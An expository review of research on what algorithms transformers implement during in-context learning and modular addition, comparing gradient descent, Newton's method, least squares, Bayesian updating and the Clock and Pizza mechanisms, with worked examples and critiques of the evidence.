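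Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers: three to set up the first matrix, one for each iteration and five to read out the answer. By that construction, 12 layers are enough for four iterations. The trained model matches about 20 iterations by layer 9, so it can't be using the weights from the proof. If it runs Newton's method, it does so in some other way, and comparing predictions gives no direct evidence of a matrix M in its internal states.

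### From an algorithm to a rate of convergence

BFGS, another textbook method, estimates the inverse matrix from how the gradient changes between steps. In the same comparison, the number of BFGS steps that best matched each layer also rose linearly from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximately implement some second-order method, not Newton's method in particular. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

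The paper's title also became narrower. The 2023 workshop version was called *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, and in its abstract transformers "learn to implement" such methods. In the 2024 abstract they "learn to approximate" them, and the new title claims only second-order convergence rates for linear regression. A convergence rate is a theoretical curve, so the new title describes a match in behaviour, which is much closer to what the experiments measured.

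The contrast with gradient descent has also become less clear. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++, the variant found in the earlier trained networks, can reach an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to

log κ + log log(1/ε)

where κ is the condition number. For plain gradient descent the corresponding expression is κ log(1/ε). With κ = 100 and ε = one in a million, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 7 steps against 1,400. GD++ therefore converges as fast as a second-order method, although it began as gradient descent with one extra operation. Vladymyrov and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the resemblance to Newton's method, and it would also account for the model's success on the ill-conditioned data.

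The speed comes from stacking attention layers. A linear attention layer multiplies queries, keys and values computed from the same vectors, so it can triple the highest power of the data. Over several layers that power can grow exponentially, as it does over the steps of Newton's method, while in plain gradient descent it grows only linearly. Deep attention networks in general can therefore converge quickly, so fast convergence does not show that a network implements a particular algorithm.

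Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that in every linear transformer, whatever its weights, the prediction at each layer equals the query multiplied by some weight vector that depends on the examples. One can therefore describe the layers of even an untrained linear transformer as a series of estimates of w, so the existence of such a series is no evidence of learning. The theorem doesn't cover softmax models such as the 12-layer one.

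They also trained linear transformers on sequences with different amounts of noise, and the models outperformed GD++. Rescaling the targets helped, because it lets a model make more cautious predictions when the data are noisy. A term resembling momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, also helped. What a network learns therefore depends on the range of tasks it is trained on. Akyürek and colleagues had similarly found that it depends on noise and depth.

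Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-Context Newton's Method?*, extended the proofs that a transformer could run such algorithms to logistic regression, where the target is a yes or a no. A proof of this kind is not evidence that a trained transformer does run the algorithm. It does add to the algorithms a transformer might be running, so anyone who claims it runs a particular one has more alternatives to rule out.

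### Exact solutions in small transformers

Another possible explanation is that the network computes the least squares formula directly, without taking successive steps towards the solution. In *Ordinary Least Squares Is a Special Case of Transformer*, Tan and Zhao (2026) prove that a single linear attention layer followed by two more matrices can produce exactly the least squares predictions for a data set. But they calculate the weights from that data set, including its targets, so a new data set would generally need new weights. In the regression test bed, one fixed set of weights has to handle every sequence.

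Their experiment is also very limited. They fixed the form of the layer, left one number free and trained it on 500 points from the line y = 2x with a little noise. The number converged to the value their theory gives. The result shows that training can find the right setting once someone has built the algorithm in, but not that a network would discover the algorithm.

Katsuyuki Hagiwara looked for an exact solution in networks with more freedom. His task has one number in each input, and the least squares prediction for a query u is

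ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the targets. The difficult part is dividing by V. Linear attention can only multiply and add, and gradient descent gets around the division by repeating those two operations. But most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

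*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, July 2026) describes a two-layer network that uses this division. The first layer subtracts the averages from the inputs and targets. The second produces a vector with two large entries, V and −V, and two tiny ones. Layer normalisation divides this vector by its standard deviation, which is about V/√2, so a tiny entry proportional to C becomes one proportional to C/V.

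Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this shape and tested them on 1,000 new sequences. Under the construction, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer should rise and fall with 1/V across these sequences. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two networks. It was 0.51 in the most accurate network, and Hagiwara accepts that this network probably solves the task in another way.

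A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), prevents the query from affecting the averages. Again two of the ten networks had correlations above 0.9, but this time one of them was the most accurate of the ten. Hagiwara fitted that network's output with a sum of ten terms, including those of the least squares formula, and obtained an R² of 0.99997. The fitted coefficients of the three terms in the formula were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, where theory gives 1, 1 and −1. The other seven coefficients were close to zero.

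That fit is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the training target was the least squares prediction itself, and any network that learned the task well would produce nearly the same R² and coefficients. A fit to the network's largest single contribution to the output is more informative, and there the coefficients differed considerably from the construction. That fit also included several terms outside the formula, which contributions from elsewhere in the network cancelled. Hagiwara attributes this to the many ways a transformer can represent the same calculation. He also chose some of the ten terms because they improved the fit to those other contributions.

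The network's average squared error was 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate had an error of 0.000061, so accuracy can't show whether the network uses gradient descent or the exact formula. Hagiwara suggests that two layers may be too few to compute four gradient steps. The correlation with 1/V is better evidence for the exact formula, because it concerns an internal quantity with a definite role in the algorithm. In the other eight networks, that correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, although seven of them also matched least squares with an error below 0.0004.

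## Testing a matched algorithm on inputs it was not matched on

An algorithm such as least squares gives a definite answer on every valid input, including inputs not used to match it to a network. Anyone who says a network implements least squares is therefore predicting how the network will behave on larger numbers, inputs that point in new directions, and the same examples in a different order. Researchers check these predictions with out-of-distribution tests, which use kinds of input absent from the network's training data.

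### What least squares predicts about new inputs

Some of these predictions are exact. Multiplying all the targets by ten multiplies the least squares prediction for the query by exactly ten. Rotating all the inputs in the same way, including the query, leaves the prediction unchanged, because it depends on the inputs only through their dot products. Reordering the examples doesn't change the prediction either.

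Gradient descent from zero and Newton's method share these properties, so the tests can't distinguish between the three algorithms, but a network that clearly lacks the properties implements none of them. The tests have no free parameters because they compare a network's predictions on new inputs with its predictions on the original ones.

A network that fails on unfamiliar inputs may still implement an algorithm approximately, or only on familiar inputs. An eight-digit pocket calculator, for example, does add, although it can't add nine-digit numbers, and an engineer who knows how it adds can predict where it will fail. But a printed table of sums up to 99 + 99 also gives right answers only within its range, and it doesn't add. So anyone who limits the claim to familiar inputs needs either evidence about the network's internal steps or an explanation of why it fails where it does.

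Without one of these, the claim means only that the network's outputs are close to those of least squares on the kind of data it was trained on. This behavioural match is expected. Least squares makes the best possible predictions on the usual noise-free regression tasks, so any network that learns the task well will come close to it.

### Precision and scale

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, asked whether transformers are as precise as the algorithms they seem to match. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. If each layer carries out a step of an algorithm, extra layers should keep reducing the error until only rounding error remains. With the 32-bit numbers they used, that limit is a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴, which gradient descent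 reaches with enough steps.

At first the transformers' error fell faster with each layer than gradient descent's did with each step, as Fu and colleagues had found, but then it levelled off. Going from 32 to 64 layers barely changed the error, which in the deepest models stayed near 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the limit.

Liu and colleagues infer that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms. The levelling-off of the error is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because gradient descent with inaccurate arithmetic would level off too. Suppose each layer halves the error in a prediction but also adds a new error of 0.00005. The error then settles at 0.0001, a squared error of 10⁻⁸, however many more layers are added.

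Changing the scale of the problem gave a result that is harder to explain away. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer, then made the targets ten times as large but left the inputs unchanged. With a fixed number of gradient steps, errors would become ten times as large and squared errors a hundred times as large. The transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, so its typical error grew about 10,000-fold. Inaccurate arithmetic with a constant percentage error can't produce that growth. Someone defending the claim that the transformer implements gradient descent would have to argue that the larger numbers pushed the network's internal quantities out of the range where its approximation works.

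Some evidence supports that defence. Gradient descent needs only three kinds of operation: copying numbers between positions, applying fixed linear maps, and multiplying numbers together. Two-layer transformers learned copying and linear maps to an error of 10⁻⁸, but on multiplication even an eight-layer transformer reached only 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues also proved that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly. The head's output is an average of value vectors that are linear in the inputs, and an average can't exceed the largest value. If the inputs grow a thousandfold, that limit also grows a thousandfold, but the squares grow a millionfold.

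Networks that multiply their inputs directly, such as those with linear attention, don't have this limit. The researchers trained networks of this kind to reproduce gradient steps. One of them, applied repeatedly, reached an error of about 10⁻¹³ and did far better on the larger targets. This control shows that a network that does take gradient steps can pass both tests. Because the steps themselves were the training targets, it isn't evidence that networks find gradient descent unaided.

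### Inputs in unfamiliar directions

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested the prediction about rotation. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on sequences of 40 examples whose inputs had 20 numbers each. All the training inputs were combinations of the same ten directions, and the test inputs lay in the ten directions at right angles to these. This change only rotates the inputs, so least squares remains just as accurate. The transformer did well in the training directions and badly in the others. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of input, its error rose gradually as the share from the new directions increased.

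Hill and colleagues also tested the most natural restricted version of the claim, that the transformer runs least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignores the rest. They removed the unfamiliar part of every input and applied least squares to what remained. The transformer's errors did not follow the resulting error curve either, so the restricted claim fails too.

A second experiment gives evidence against another explanation, that the network misreads its inputs. The network reads them through a matrix of weights, and training inputs confined to ten directions provide almost no information about how to set the weights for the other ten. Later layers might then be running least squares on distorted inputs. But the results were very similar in the second experiment, where the inputs varied in all 20 directions and only the true regression weights lay in a ten-dimensional subspace.

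In this second experiment, ordinary least squares was no longer the best method for the training tasks, which complicates the result. A method that uses the restriction needs only ten examples to find the weights, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20. A network that implemented this better method well would fail once the restriction no longer held, so its failure would not mean that it had implemented least squares poorly.

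For each prompt, Hill and colleagues also collected the internal vectors from which the model computes its predictions and found the directions in which these vectors vary most. On familiar prompts, the top two directions were nearly the same every time, a pattern they call a spectral signature. A simple statistical boundary around this pattern contained 94 per cent of new prompts of the familiar kind but only 19 per cent of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a transformer trained on all 20 directions, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent.

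Prompts with a clearer signature also had lower errors. So the signature could help warn a user that a model is outside its range, though it doesn't show which algorithm the model runs within that range.

### Attacks designed for one method and tried on another

Researchers can search for inputs on which two methods disagree instead of choosing new inputs by hand. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues did this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), using hijacking attacks, which alter one or more examples so that a model gives a particular wrong answer. If a transformer implements an algorithm, an attack designed for that algorithm should make the transformer give the same wrong answer. Von Oswald had led the earlier work that matched a linear attention layer to a gradient step.

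The two-example problem used earlier to illustrate that match shows how an attack works. The examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and one gradient step with η/N = 0.1 predicts

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

An attacker who wants a prediction of 30 can replace the target 4 with 49, since 0.1 × (6 + 49 × 6) = 30. Given the same altered examples, (1, 2) and (2, 49), exact least squares finds w = (2 + 98)/(1 + 4) = 20 and predicts 20 × 3 = 60. The attack distorts both predictions, but only the first equals the 30 the attacker wanted, so checking for that value distinguishes the two methods.

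Anwar and colleagues derived attacks of this kind against a single step of gradient descent and tried them on trained networks. Single linear attention layers gave almost exactly the answers the attacks were designed to produce. GPT-2-style transformers, whatever their depth, made large errors but did not give the intended answers, so they were not taking a single gradient step.

Attacks designed for least squares had similar effects on some of the transformers but not on others. Attacks designed for the transformers usually left least squares with a very different prediction from the transformer's. For both kinds of attack, the two predictions differed more as the attacker's target moved further from the correct answer.

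Attacks found by searching for a network's weaknesses are hard to interpret. Even if a transformer approximated least squares well on nearly all inputs, the search would target the rare inputs where the approximation is worst, and exact least squares would not have these weaknesses. Attacks derived from least squares avoid this problem, and they are the ones that had some success.

Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between small transformers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, but poorly between larger ones. They suggest that large transformers may learn different algorithms from the same training procedure. But they also say that their evidence isn't mechanistic, and that the networks might be carrying out one algorithm with different internal settings. In either case, a match found in one trained network may not hold for another with the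 same design.

### From regression networks to language models

Those transformers were all trained on regression. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made a bolder claim about language models trained on ordinary text. It described in-context learning as an implicit form of finetuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. In this account, the model computes something like gradients from the examples in its prompt and applies them as it runs.

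The argument starts from a similarity in form. Without the softmax, the examples add Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) to an attention head's output, where q is the query vector and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of example token i. This equals ΔW q, with

ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

A gradient step on a linear layer also changes the layer's weights by a sum of products, each of an error and an input. But the equation for ΔW holds for any values vᵢ, whether or not they are errors on a task, so even a head with random weights has this form. Evidence that language models perform gradient descent has to come from comparing in-context learning with actual finetuning. Dai and colleagues also made this comparison and reported that the two behave similarly.

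Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined that comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found a flaw in one of its measures. For each attention layer, the measure starts with the output for a question with no examples in the prompt. It is the cosine similarity between two changes in that output, one from adding examples to the prompt and the other from finetuning the model. But Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting to get these changes.

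This scaling can make unrelated changes look similar. Let z be the original output, and let the two procedures add random vectors r and r′, at right angles to z and to each other, with squared lengths three times that of z. Both new outputs are then twice as long as z. After scaling, the changes are proportional to r − z and r′ − z, which share the term −z. Their cosine similarity is

|z|²/(2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4

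although the procedures have nothing in common. Without the scaling it would be zero. On real tasks, leaving out the scaling lowered the average score from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues also ran the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. The table gives the scores on five text classification datasets, using the corrected measure for attention outputs and a similar one for the changes in attention weights.

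| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The untrained model scored at least as high as the trained model for attention outputs on four of the five datasets, so those scores are no evidence of a learned algorithm. The paper's abstract goes too far in extending this conclusion to similarity scores in general, because the trained model scored clearly higher for attention weights on SST5 and Subj.

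Another reason to doubt a close match is that a layer's output during in-context learning depends only on earlier layers, whereas ordinary finetuning adjusts each layer using gradients that pass back through the later ones. When Deutch and colleagues finetuned each layer without information from later layers, the average scores rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights, still far below 1.

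Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the prediction that the order of the examples makes no difference to in-context learning. Order makes no difference to gradient descent because it averages the gradient over all the examples before each step. The researchers gave LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied substantially. Variants of gradient descent that update the weights after each example, or after a few, do depend on order, but in-context learning was significantly more sensitive to order than those variants.

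The result rules out an exact match with any method that ignores order. It is weaker evidence against an approximate match, since a language model reads its prompt from left to right and would probably make some order-dependent errors whatever it was computing. But Shen and colleagues also found that the ten most probable next words overlapped less between in-context learning and finetuning than between two in-context runs with different orders. They finetuned single value matrices too, in case the model performs gradient descent on only a small part of itself, and again found a clear gap. They acknowledge that they could not try every possible part.

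The argument from sparsity is weaker than the others. In a model of LLaMa's size, the query and key matrices that von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. But the constructed matrices have those zeros because the construction keeps x and y in separate entries of each vector. A model could mix the entries and undo the mixing in its weights, so that it computed the same thing without sparse matrices.

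Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that transformers can simulate gradient descent from the claim that models trained on ordinary text do so. Neither re-examination found good evidence for the second claim.

### Learning curves and Bayes' rule

Researchers have also described in-context learning as Bayesian updating. On this view, a model starts with a prior probability for each task that a prompt might involve and revises these probabilities after every example. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the learning curve that this would produce. After n examples, the probability that the model gives to the correct next one is

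Σ ρₘpₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘpₘⁿ

where ρₘ is the prior probability of task m and pₘ is the probability of a correct example under that task.

Suppose there are two possible tasks. The right one has a prior of 0.1 and gives correct examples a probability of 0.9, while the wrong one has a prior of 0.9 and gives them 0.3. The formula's probability for the next correct example is then 0.36 at the start, 0.45 after one example, 0.60 after two and 0.88 after five.

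Arora and colleagues fitted this law, with an extra parameter for how much each example counts, and three other laws that have no Bayesian derivation. They used small transformers trained on artificial text and seven Gemma and Llama language models. The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. For the middle column, they fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of the curve and used the fit to predict the rest.

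| Law | Artificial text, whole curve | Artificial text, predicted from first 5% | Language models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

No law fits the whole curves much better than the others. The Bayesian law best predicted the later part of the curve, which is a harder test but still uses the same kind of prompt. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian account is compatible with language models' behaviour, but say they have not proved that the models are Bayesian learners.

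Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property, which Bayesian updating must have whatever the prior if the order of the data carries no information. The property is that a learner's predictions do not drift, on average, when it continues the data with its own guesses. It holds because a learner gains no new information about the world from its own guesses.

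A coin shows how this works. A Bayesian who starts with all biases equally likely and then sees three heads in four tosses gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If the Bayesian imagines a head, the chance for the toss after that becomes 5/7, and if a tail, 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so imagining a toss has changed nothing on average.

Falck and colleagues gave language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from what is expected of a Bayesian learner, even over short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test about patients' symptoms,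 written in ordinary language. They conclude that in-context learning in the models they tested is not Bayesian.

They had considered the defence that a model might be only approximately Bayesian. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each generated item, the chance of at least one lapse is 22 per cent over 25 items and 63 per cent over 100. For this reason they relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. Failures on short continuations are therefore more convincing than failures on long ones.

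However, the test applies only to learners that treat the order of examples as irrelevant. A language model has been trained on many lists of numbers that contain trends, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for trends could make predictions that drift. The results rule out the simple model in which examples are independent draws from one fixed task. The Bayesian learning curve is based on this model, and the order effects in LLaMa-7B also count against it.

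### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict a physical system almost perfectly without representing the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, but that accuracy alone doesn't show that it learned those laws.

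The researchers then finetuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Its predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

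The five formulas may exaggerate how much the network's behaviour changed between samples. If no simple formula describes a set of predictions, the search will return whichever one fits slightly better, which can easily differ from sample to sample. The comparison also seems uneven, because the comparison model received the masses while the transformer had only positions, and almost nothing about a planet's own mass can be inferred from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a sun, but the force on them differs.

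Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness with a broader test that did not rely on any single formula. They finetuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks, each a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that organised its predictions around these quantities should give similar answers for similar states. Instead, the network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

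In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way coordinates were fed into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, initially random. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore started out unrelated, and training linked them only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its vector had an R² of 0.86, so the network could hardly compute a planet's distance from the sun accurately.

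Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make long predictions stable. They found that which physical quantities they could recover from the internal states with a linear formula depended on how many earlier positions the network could use.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
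| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did, while one given two positions seems to predict from the force at the current position, as Newton did. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one that represents Newton's force less well.

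The R² of 0.999 for force is itself only a fit, and a high value is almost guaranteed here. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where r is its position and a its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. If a network's internal state contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear formula can recover the force by subtraction, whether or not the network ever used force to make the prediction.

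Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would perform better in situations unlike those in training. Giving a simulated planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit could test this. A network that computes the force could work out the new path from two positions after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions in its input would still be using points from the old orbit, and its predictions should be wrong until those points have dropped out.

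## Trigonometric formulas fitted inside networks that learn modular addition

Researchers can also fit formulas to a network's weights and internal activity, which lets them check a proposed algorithm at several stages of the computation. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 is 13 and the count starts again after 12. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Finding the month six months after August is also modular addition, and according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B does it with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary addition.

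Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly from a fraction of the possible sums. Their weights and activity then follow sine and cosine waves very closely. Researchers agree about the waves but have repeatedly revised their account of how the networks use them.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues studied the trained weights and worked out an algorithm that later papers call the Clock.

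1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, and the point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b into those of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a+b−c)). This is highest when c is the sum.

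A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

The first evidence was the periodic structure of the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of these. Nanda and colleagues then fitted waves at the five frequencies to three parts of the computation.

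| Part of the network | Fitted formula | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.4 million logits | Five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) | 95% |
| The ten combinations of neurons that the logits depend on | cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) | 93–98% |
| Single neurons | Products and sums of waves at one frequency | Over 85% for 433 of 512 neurons |

They also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives right answers more probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten combinations of neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

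The ablations are good evidence that the network relies on these frequencies. The 95 per cent fit to the logits is less informative than it seems, because any score that depends only on a + b − c is a sum of waves at the 56 frequencies, however the network computes it. The surprising result is that five frequencies are enough. None of the fits shows how the network multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb), as step 2 requires. Nanda and colleagues attributed that step to the attention heads and neurons together.

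### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network on sums modulo 59, but fixed its attention so that every head gave all positions the same weight. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly, but it could not use attention to multiply, and its neurons received only the average of the two numbers' points.

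That average is the midpoint between them, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front moves the midpoint closer to the centre the further apart a and b are on the circle.

To find the sum, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. On a clock face, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both make 8, but their midpoints lie at 4 o'clock and 10 o'clock, on opposite sides. Doubling the two angles brings both to 8 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for the network's neurons, which apply a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero: |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logits are

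|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza, since each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc inside the circle.

Suppose a network has only one frequency, with k = 1, and has to add 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock. The Clock gives 8 a score of 1 and every other answer a lower score, so it outputs 8. In the Pizza, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, so every answer scores 0 and the scores don't favour 8. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint and gets the same scores, although it adds up to 10. Other pairs that add up to 8 don't have this problem.

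| Inputs | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an odd p such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For 0 and 29, the factor is 0.03, so a little noise can change the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the network with fixed attention, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent and fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention scored 100 per cent with three circles, and the distance made no difference.

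### Two formulas that fit each other

For each circle separately, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent. This clearly favours the Pizza, but someone who had never thought of it might have accepted 75 per cent as rough support for the Clock.

The Clock formula fits a Pizza's logits this well because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Over all pairs, this factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2. The best multiple of the Clock formula therefore explains

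(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π²

or 81 per cent of the variance in the logits of an exact Pizza. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, report the same figure for artificial Pizza logits, and find that the Pizza formula explains 81 per cent of an artificial Clock's. The share of variance explained can't separate the algorithms unless someone compares the two formulas directly.

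Zhong and colleagues revised the Clock account because of two qualitative differences, which they turned into measures. One of these, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the effect on a logit of a small change in the vector for a and the effect of the same change in the vector for b. In a Pizza, only the average of the vectors matters, so the effects are identical and the measure is 1. In an exact Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, and the cosine similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

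Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among input pairs (a, b) the same distance apart, divided by that score's spread over all pairs. It is 0 for an exact Pizza, because the distance between a and b determines the score. In an exact Clock, the right answer always has the same score, so the spread over all pairs is 0 and the ratio is undefined. The value for a real network that approximates the Clock therefore comes from its small departures from the formula.

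| | Exact Pizza | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention | Exact Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Undefined |

The network with fixed attention is close to an exact Pizza. Zhong and colleagues classed the network with ordinary attention as a Clock, though its gradient symmetricity is 0.33, noticeably above an exact Clock's value of zero.

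Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention to see how a network's design affects the algorithm. At an attention rate of 0, every position had the same weight, and at a rate of 1 the network used ordinary attention. As the rate rose, networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks changed only at a higher rate, which the researchers attribute to the greater capacity of these networks' other layers. They also think that some networks run a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

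Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and about a tenth of their deeper networks did. The others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves and still got every sum right. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these networks.

They also define a Pizza by the pattern in its logits, because real networks compute that pattern in more complicated ways than the textbook version does. Calling a network a Pizza therefore mostly describes its outputs and leaves open what its neurons do.

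### Neurons that add up an integral

Researchers knew what entered and left the neurons of a Pizza network, but they had established this by running every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained the step between. They studied networks with fixed attention and found that nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Apart from the distance factor, a neuron receives

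cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

where φ is its input phase, a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave. The neuron then adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + ψ), where ψ is its output phase.

In the trained weights, ψ was almost exactly twice φ. A straight line described the relation with an R² above 0.99, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates the integral

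∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

taken once around the circle. Students learn to estimate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. Here, each neuron supplies one rectangle.

The doubling comes from ReLU, which sets the negative half of a wave to zero. The resulting wave has several frequency components, including one at twice the original frequency. Because the output weights have doubled phases, that component adds up across neurons, while the others cancel because the neurons' phases are spread around the circle.

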